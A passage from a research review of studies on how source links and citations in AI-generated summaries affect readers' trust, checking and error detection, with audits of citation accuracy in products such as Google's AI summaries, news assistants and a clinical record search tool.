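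SymGen's experiment came closest to testing the effect of wrong links, since each altered number was linked to the wrong statistic. But the researchers never paired a wrong number with a correct link, or a correct number with a wrong one. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate a summary's accuracy. But one of the legal editors described beginning to lose confidence when the display showed a single highlight and it was wrong. Wrong links are common enough for these effects to matter. At the rate found in the Traceable Text check, a summary with 100 links would contain seven or eight wrong ones.

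Error detection in long sources is also untested. The court cases were the longest single documents in these studies, but researchers measured only time on them, not accuracy. A reader can get through a whole 300-word note without links. Links might save far more time in a 100-page source, but they might also encourage people to read only the highlighted lines and miss a correction elsewhere.

None of the five studies included intelligence analysts. The legal editors and clinicians were the most similar, since they check documents at work, but the researchers did not score how many errors either group caught. Without links, analysts might notice more errors than patients do, which would leave less room for links to help.

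## Experiments on trust and reliance

Many experiments on links between AI-generated text and its sources measure only how much people trust the text, not whether they accept the correct statements and reject the wrong ones.

### Story Assistant's coloured underlines

Story Assistant is a research tool for people who write about climate change for film, television and other media. Xu, Zhao and colleagues describe it in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (2026), an extended abstract presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. When a user asks a question, the tool finds relevant extracts in 162 research documents. An open model, GPT-OSS-120b, then writes an answer containing word-for-word quotations with numbered citation badges.

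Models sometimes misquote, so a separate program looks for each quotation in the source and scores the match from 0 to 1. The score determines the colour of the underline:

| Best match found | Score | Underline |
|---|---|---|
| The same words, ignoring formatting and punctuation | 1.0 | Green |
| Many of the same words, with gaps or rewording | 0.4–1.0 | Green from 0.8, yellow below |
| Only three or more isolated keywords | Below 0.4 | Red |

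Clicking an underlined quotation opens the document at the matching passage. The colour of the underline shows how closely the quotation matches the passage, so a quotation altered as slightly as sentence B of the incident report might still have a green underline.

The 26 participants were creative professionals who had worked on climate-related stories. Each developed story ideas for 20 minutes with the coloured version and 20 minutes with a baseline, and half started with each version. The baseline had the same citation badges, which showed a document's details when hovered over and opened it when clicked, but its quotations were plain text. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect.

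| Average per person | Baseline | Coloured | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | 0.036 |
| Ease of verification (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.38 | 0.673 |
| Information overload (1–7) | 2.15 | 2.88 | 0.066 |
| Citation hovers | 3.46 | 21.35 | Below 0.001 |
| Source views | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.256 |
| Source views under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.040 |

The abstract reports more source views, but that increase could easily be due to chance. The evidence for higher trust isn't strong either. The researchers made 16 comparisons of this kind, and only the increase in hovers meets the p-value threshold of about 0.003 that a common correction for that many would require.

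### Did the colours calibrate trust?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the colours may support trust calibration, because trust and checking both increased. But participants rated their trust in the whole system, once per version. The same model wrote the answers in both versions with the same settings, so the coloured answers were presumably no more accurate. People might reasonably trust a tool more because it flags its own mistakes, or they might just find green underlines reassuring. A single rating per version can't distinguish between these explanations.

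The increase in hovers is less impressive than it looks because 525 of the 555 hovers in the coloured version were on underlines, which the baseline didn't have. Hovers on citation badges, which both versions had, fell by about two thirds, from 3.46 per person in the baseline to about 1.2 (30 in total) in the coloured version. An underline also runs the length of a quotation, so a pointer is more likely to cross it by accident than to cross a small badge.

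The coloured version was also the only one with clickable quotations and a three-dimensional graph of how the documents were related. Only six people clicked on the graph, so it probably had little effect. But clicking a quotation took readers straight to the right passage, which could by itself explain the extra short visits to sources.

The warnings were reliable. The program gave 84 of the 1,340 quotations a yellow or red score, and the researchers found that 79 of these were wrong: 37 were invented, 36 were misattributed and six were paraphrases presented as quotations. However, they didn't review the other 1,256. If 5% of those were wrong, about 63 bad quotations would have had green underlines, and the program would have flagged only 56% of the errors.

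The best evidence for calibration is that people hovered more often over each low-confidence underline, as well-calibrated readers would. In data from 18 participants, low-confidence underlines received an average of 3.24 hovers each, compared with 0.86 for high-confidence ones. The paper gives sample sizes of 40 and 486 for the two groups but doesn't make clear what they count. They may be counts of hovers, since they add up to 526, almost exactly the number of hovers on underlines. If so, more than nine in ten hovers were on quotations marked as strong matches, because there were far more of these quotations.

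Either way, the readers were following the colours, so how well they directed their attention depended on the accuracy of the program's scores. They would have given little attention to a wrong quotation with a green underline. Readers who hovered over a quotation also may not have rejected it. The study measured only trust, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether participants detected errors, so nobody knows how many of the invented quotations ended up in the story ideas. The study does show that colour can draw attention to doubtful quotations, which is a precondition for calibration.

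### Trust in answers with good and bad citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also measured trust but not whether the answers were correct. They asked 303 people to put any ten questions to a GPT-4 chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one citation or five. The citations were either web pages that a search engine had found for the answer or random pages from other participants' questions.

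Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, trust was an estimated 0.39 points higher with valid citations than with none. It was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, which puts random citations only about 0.13 points above none. This only weakly supports the abstract's claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten and stayed in one group throughout, so the results look more certain than they are.

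Participants hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). They trusted those answers less, but doubt may have prompted the check rather than resulted from it. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. By that definition, a display that got people to check more would appear to have reduced their trust.

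*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives clearer evidence about bad links, from a much larger experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants rated whether AI-generated search answers were accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Reference links increased trust and willingness to share the answers, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones.

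Li and Aral varied whether the links deserved trust. A broken link gives the reader no evidence, so people should trust an answer with one no more than an answer without links. Li and Aral kept the text of the answers the same, so they didn't test whether people trusted correct answers more than wrong ones.

The same experiment included coloured highlights, with orange for text in which the AI had low confidence and, in one version, green for text in which it had high confidence. The highlights lowered trust, whereas trust rose with Story Assistant's colours. This may be because Story Assistant's colours led to a passage that readers could inspect, while the highlights showed only the AI's confidence. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

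In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do, Dugan and colleagues used a single answer that they had deliberately made about half wrong. It described the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* as a documentary and swapped its release date with that of another Beyoncé film. The 104 participants, all employees of a technology company, saw the answer beside the correct source paragraph in nine designs. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

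| Design | Trust in the AI system | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Scores or colours for factual accuracy (six designs) | 3.21–3.62 | 4.32–4.88 |
| Numbers linking the answer to source sentences | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlights on the source text used | 3.23 | 3.81 |

Participants trusted the system more when it linked to the source, but found its accuracy harder to judge. Some said the marks overwhelmed or distracted them. Everyone saw the unmarked answer first and the source links last, after six designs that had pointed out the errors, so by then they may have been rating how open the system was about its mistakes.

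Do and colleagues report a sign that the accuracy scores calibrated trust. The 17 people who at first rated the answer as fairly accurate lowered their trust after seeing the scores, while the 87 who gave lower accuracy ratings raised theirs. However, people who give an extreme first rating tend to move towards the middle on a second one even if nothing has changed. The study also had no correct answer for comparison, so it can't show whether any design helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

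### When researchers check trust against correctness

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared people's decisions with the right answers. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither. In the table, confidence is how sure people were of their own final answers, on a seven-point scale.

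| Theta's response | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct final answers | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With links | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone reduced both overreliance (agreeing when Theta was wrong) and underreliance (disagreeing when it was right). The drop in underreliance could be due to chance, but links had a significantly different effect on wrong answers than on right ones, as calibration requires. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

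When Theta was wrong, links raised people's average confidence rating from 4.92 to 5.43, even though about two thirds of them still answered incorrectly.

These results come from unusually hard questions. The researchers chose ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. The links led to whole web pages that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor links might not help and could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

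They also found that overreliance was lower when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One wrong answer from Theta put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three questions produced such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so something else about those questions may explain the difference. If the effect is real, showing a summary's "highly likely" next to the source's "likely" might also make readers more cautious.

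*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) provides more recent support. It tests citations that open a floating window with the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim about data. In one online experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the program code. These opposite shifts are a sign of calibration, but they don't show what people would do with a claim. The researchers presume that citations worked better than code for incorrect claims because the steps were easier to follow.

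In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) measured how explanations changed people's trust in answers drawn from retrieved documents. Source attribution increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and people's trust didn't always match the quality of the answer.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people correct or incorrect answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answers came with one of several indicators of the AI's confidence or its sources, or with none. The indicators had a small effect on people's perceptions, including trust and perceived accuracy, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The initial effect is more relevant to provenance displays than its disappearance, because in everyday use readers rarely have someone to tell them which answers are wrong.

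### The argument that cheap checks calibrate trust

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explaining an AI system's advice improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the advice. In their main example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze. A person given only that answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its route, the person can follow it, accept it if it works, and solve only the mazes where it fails. The person and the system together can then do better than either would alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person.

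Many explanations don't allow this kind of check. A system that wrongly labels a film review as positive may highlight praise for the special effects. The highlight shows what led to the label, but a reader would have to read the rest of the review to see that the critic disliked the film. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace.

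Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's advice, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Only three of the other 24 had that result, and in those three people also achieved it without explanations, using just the AI's advice and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did so. Many of the other 24 tests also involved predictions that nobody could have verified at the time, such as whether a defendant would reoffend.

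A link to a source passage is more like the Einstein example than the film review, so the argument is a reason to use provenance displays. Traceable Text's accuracy gains are consistent with it. SymGen's results are a reason for caution, because its links made checking faster but didn't help people find more errors.

A link to the wrong passage doesn't disprove a claim, because another passage may support it, just as the maze may have another way through when one route runs into a wall. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits and a system that identifies the closest one. Drawing the route to that exit doesn't prove it is the closest, since the person needs the routes to all three to compare them. Similarly, a link to the sentence about the stolen password doesn't rule out the software flaw.

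### The argument that links reassure people who don't check

The opposing argument is that readers treat the mere presence of a link as evidence. Both arguments fit into one simple calculation. Checking a statement is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the statement is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the cost of passing the error on and c is the cost of checking.

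Linking a statement to its source makes it faster to check, but can also make checking seem unnecessary. Suppose that 10% of statements are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and correcting an error later would take 20 minutes. Checking a statement then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes, which justifies spending half a minute following a link but not three minutes searching the source. If the link also leads the reader to believe that only 2% of statements are wrong, the reader expects a check to save only 0.32 minutes and doesn't bother, although the real error rate is still 10%.

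Li and Aral found that broken links raised trust as much as working links did, which is strong evidence that the mere presence of links reassures readers. Indicators of confidence can have a similar effect. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, some participants thought citations showed how ChatGPT had reached its answer, but the tests of influence found that they may not.

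But reassurance appears mostly in ratings, and Kim and colleagues' data on decisions give it less support. Of their 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. The table shows what people did when Theta was wrong:

| Links | Accepted Theta's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No links | 80.5% |
| Links, but the person opened none | 75.8% |
| The person opened at least one | 63.0% |

The middle figure is slightly lower than the first, which suggests that unopened links did not strongly reassure people. The most careful readers had presumably opened a link and so counted in the bottom row, which should have raised the middle figure. But people may have left links unopened when they already knew the answer, which would make non-clickers look less gullible. Participants also saw some answers with links and some without, and 29 of them said they had overruled Theta when it gave no sources. Someone who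 saw only linked answers might react differently.

The bottom row shows that people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time even when they opened a source. They had to search a whole web page for the relevant fact, so a link to the exact sentence might have helped more.

### An experiment to separate the two effects

Most studies compare a plain text with one that has working links. That changes two things at once, because readers see a sign that evidence exists and can also reach it more quickly. A better experiment would vary the two separately, giving each reader one of four versions of a summary with the full source always available:

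- Plain: no marks, and the reader has to search the source.
- Hidden links: no marks, but clicking any sentence opens its passage.
- Labels: numbers that name a document but don't open anything.
- Full display: numbers that open the exact passage.

Everyone would learn in a practice round how to reach the source in their version. The table shows made-up overreliance rates under three assumptions about how links work:

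| Version | Only cheap checks matter | Only reassurance matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Hidden links | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Labels | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Full display | 50% | 80% | 60% |

If both effects exist, the full display still outperforms the plain summary by ten percentage points. Researchers who compared only those two versions would consider this a success and miss that the visible numbers had halved the benefit.

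The summaries should cover long reports, and about one statement in ten should be wrong, a lower error rate than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Some errors should be invented claims, like the ransom claim, and others should be small changes, like "highly likely". A few correct statements should link to the wrong passage.

An experiment that asks people to judge every statement in a summary would prompt them to check more than usual. A better design would have them write a short briefing from the summary before judging any statements, and count how many planted errors end up in the briefing. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of measure. In one task, a model's summary of a text changed the purpose of sneezing from flushing out particulates to flushing out cells, and the researchers checked whether people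 repeated such errors in their written answers.

After writing the briefing, participants could accept or reject each statement and rate their confidence in it. The software would record which passages they had opened and for how long. Researchers should report acceptance separately for right and wrong statements. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares AI-written explanations, retrieved passages and full source texts. It measures reliance as the share of all answers that people accept, and also measures how accurately people judge the answers.

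Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes and would judge the person's strategy instead. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure person is right 60% of the time, they argue, relying on the system is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They also point out that two identical loan applicants can have different outcomes, which makes the same decision right in one case and wrong in the other. This second problem hardly arises with summaries, because the source determines whether a claim is supported. Experimenters can address the first by giving participants a score that deducts points for passing on errors and for time spent. Skipping a check that wasn't worth making would then not lower their score.

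To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in overreliance as large as the ten points Kim and colleagues found, an experiment would need about 310 judgements of wrong statements with quick checks and another 310 without. One person's judgements tend to be alike, so doubling those numbers would be safer. If each participant read 60 statements, six of them wrong, the experiment would then need about 200 people. Testing whether visible marks weaken the benefit of quick checks would take roughly four times as many people.

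Recruiting that many intelligence analysts is unrealistic, given that the studies described earlier included only five, ten and 23. Researchers could run the full experiment with students trained in the sourcing rules, then repeat only the hidden-links and full-display versions with a smaller group of analysts. These two versions differ only in their visible marks, so comparing them would test whether the marks make analysts check less.

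## Citation errors and source checking in products people use

People in experiments usually check statements because a researcher has asked them to. Click records from real products show how often people open a source without being asked, and audits show whether the cited sources support the statements.

### Clicks on the sources in Google's summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses data from 900 US adults who let an app record the web pages they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches. When the researchers repeated those searches in April, 18% produced an AI-generated summary above the results. Participants clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to results pages that had one.

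| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The remaining visits led to another Google page or a different site.

The 1% is an estimate, because the researchers inferred a click when the next page a person visited matched one of the first three links in the summary. They would have missed a click on a fourth link, or on a source that Google had replaced by April. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they credited every click on it to the summary. In Pew's later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) add that a phone may show no sources until the user expands the summary,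 so some people who didn't click may never have seen a link.

Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on fewer results when a summary was present, even after allowing for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they make no causal claim. Stronger causal evidence comes from a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, who studied 1,000 users over two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the summaries in the experiment cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Users could still benefit if they were equally satisfied with less effort.

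### Why people leave links closed

A low click rate may mean that people trust the summary too much, that little depends on the answer, or that the summary gave them what they wanted. If someone is idly wondering about an actor's age, a wrong answer does almost no harm, so it is sensible not to open the link. Browsing records can't separate these explanations. Google also shows its summaries without being asked, so some of the people in Pew's data may not have read them.

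People who ask a chatbot a question at least want its answer. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any chatbot tested. Participants often agreed with answers without looking at the references, even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate. This suggests misplaced trust more than Pew's data do, though participants may also have skipped the references because they felt little was at stake in a study.

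Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A person who clicks once a month could truthfully say so, so this survey figure is compatible with a very low click rate per answer.

### Linked summaries in research and medicine

Researchers have more reason to check sources than most search engine users. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed 258,935 queries made between February and August 2025 to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of Asta's two tools, ScholarQA, writes reports with citations in the text. Clicking a citation opens a card with supporting excerpts and a link to the paper.

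People clicked on Asta's citations at a 27% higher rate on their fourth query than on their first. This is a relative increase; for example, a rise from 10% to 12.7% would be a 27% increase. The analysts who tried *SmartBook*, by contrast, checked its sources less as they grew used to it. Asta's users may have needed a few queries to discover that they could click on the citations. People who ignored the citations may also have been more likely to stop using the tool, which could explain some of the increase.

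Users rarely clicked through to the papers themselves. They opened at least one paper from 5.5% of the ScholarQA reports that a language model rated as high quality, and from 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. If people mainly opened papers because they doubted a report, the low-rated reports should have had more clicks. Haddad and colleagues treat a click as a sign of success, and many people probably just wanted to read the paper.

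A good display can also make opening the source unnecessary. Asta's other tool lists papers with short summaries and evidence of their relevance. Its users clicked through to papers 24% less often on their fourth query than on their first, and the researchers attribute this drop to the list giving users enough context. A developer who counted only visits to the full document would miss any checking people did using the evidence in the list.

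Clinicians also use linked summaries in their daily work. Scout, a tool developed at Duke University's health system, answers questions about a single patient's record. Every claim has a citation that opens the note or data point behind it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and August 2026. Of these users, 1,768 started in the 29 days after Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts in July.

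About 60% of users whom the researchers could follow for a month used Scout again in the month after their first. Among those they could follow for six months, 46% used it in the sixth. Clinicians evidently find the tool useful, but their frequent use isn't evidence that they often check citations, since a clinician could return every week without opening one.

Scout's costs also affect which patient records its summaries can link to. The median cost was $1.51 for tasks that covered a patient's entire history and $0.13 for tasks limited to 30 days. In May 2026, users chose the entire history for 31.7% of tasks. By the end of July, Duke had replaced that option with a two-year window. A summary of those two years could have a correct citation for every claim and still omit a drug reaction from three years ago.

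The studies of intelligence analysts described earlier involved prototypes, not tools in routine use, and none recorded how often analysts open links when working to their own deadlines. An agency with a linked display could collect that information much as Asta does, by logging each click on a citation.

### Citation errors in answers about the news

Opening a source helps only if the source is relevant to the claim. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, and the BBC tested this for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants 30 common questions, such as "How did the recent LA fires start?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible.

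The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, and for loaded wording that was not in the source. They rated each problem as minor or significant.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
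| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure, which would be 18% without it. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often named sources it did not link to. One answer about the Los Angeles fires repeatedly credited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led there.

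The 31% is the share of answers with a sourcing failure, not the share of citations that were wrong. An answer could fail because it had no links, because a link led nowhere, or because the cited page did not contain the claim. Some answers had too many links. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT below an answer about the name "Gulf of America" but referred to only three of them. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations" because they suggest thorough research without supporting the claims.

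Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 128 (12%) had significant errors in those quotations. A program could catch many of these errors by comparing each quotation with the cited page, as Story Assistant does.

Web search adds errors that a summary of supplied documents doesn't have. ChatGPT falsely told the German broadcaster ZDF that it had no information on the World Cup. Other answers used satire as a factual source or linked to invented addresses. An analyst summarizing one incident report doesn't run these risks, because a display can restrict every link to that report. Claims that go beyond the cited text can occur in either setting, so only part of the 31% is relevant to the analyst.

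The broadcasters also have a stake in the results. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organisations suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Hiding the assistants' names from the journalists guarded against bias towards particular assistants, but not against bias about AI answers in general.

The assistants have changed since the study, which tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, both now superseded. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first round to 37%. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar findings from a Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026), which covered an EBU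 event in July 2026, still relied on the 2025 figures.

In a smaller test that focused on links, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Quebec's top news every day for a month and requested a specific article for each story. Only 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and the chatbots described 142 of those articles accurately, according to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*.

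### Checking Google's summaries claim by claim

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery audited Google's AI summaries in March and April 2026. They entered 55,393 trending searches, of which 13.7% produced a summary, and compared 98,020 claims with the pages that Google cited for them. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% conflicted with the cited page, and 7.0% were absent from the text that the researchers' program could retrieve. Some of the missing claims might appear in parts of a page that the program failed to load.

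This rate isn't directly comparable with the broadcasters' 31%, because it is a share of claims and theirs is a share of answers. If 11% of claims were unsupported and the errors fell at random, about 69% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would lower that figure, but the same product can still look far worse when auditors count answers instead of claims.

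Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also found that the credibility of a cited website had little to do with whether the page supported the claim, so relying on a site's reputation is a poor substitute for opening the link.

This audit can't be combined with Pew's click rate to show that readers miss 99% of unsupported claims, because the two studies used different searches a year apart and readers don't choose links at random. They may click more when a claim surprises them, and they may recognise some errors without clicking. Neither an audit nor browsing records alone can show whether readers open the faulty citations. A company could find out by auditing a sample of its answers and checking its logs for clicks on those citations.

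### Medical answers

Errors in medical answers can do more harm than errors about the news. Hu and colleagues audited Google's results on baby care and pregnancy in 2025. According to Chapekis and colleagues' account of the audit, AI summaries appeared in 84% of the results, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. These findings describe the quality of the advice and don't include a rate of citation errors.

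During a randomised trial in late 2025, reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found no fabricated content. A sample that small is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%. "Fabricated" is also narrower than "unsupported", since changing "likely" to "highly likely", as in the incident report, distorts a finding without inventing one. The trial also found that Scout cut task time by 37.6%. Yeh and colleagues, who report these results, work at the institute that developed the tool.

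The choice of model can greatly affect how easy a medical answer is to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether models, rather than finished products, back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 matched its source, compared with 69% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Three small models, including Haiku, left more than 40% of their claims without an exact quotation. A hospital that chose a small model to save money might leave clinicians with many more claims to trace by hand.
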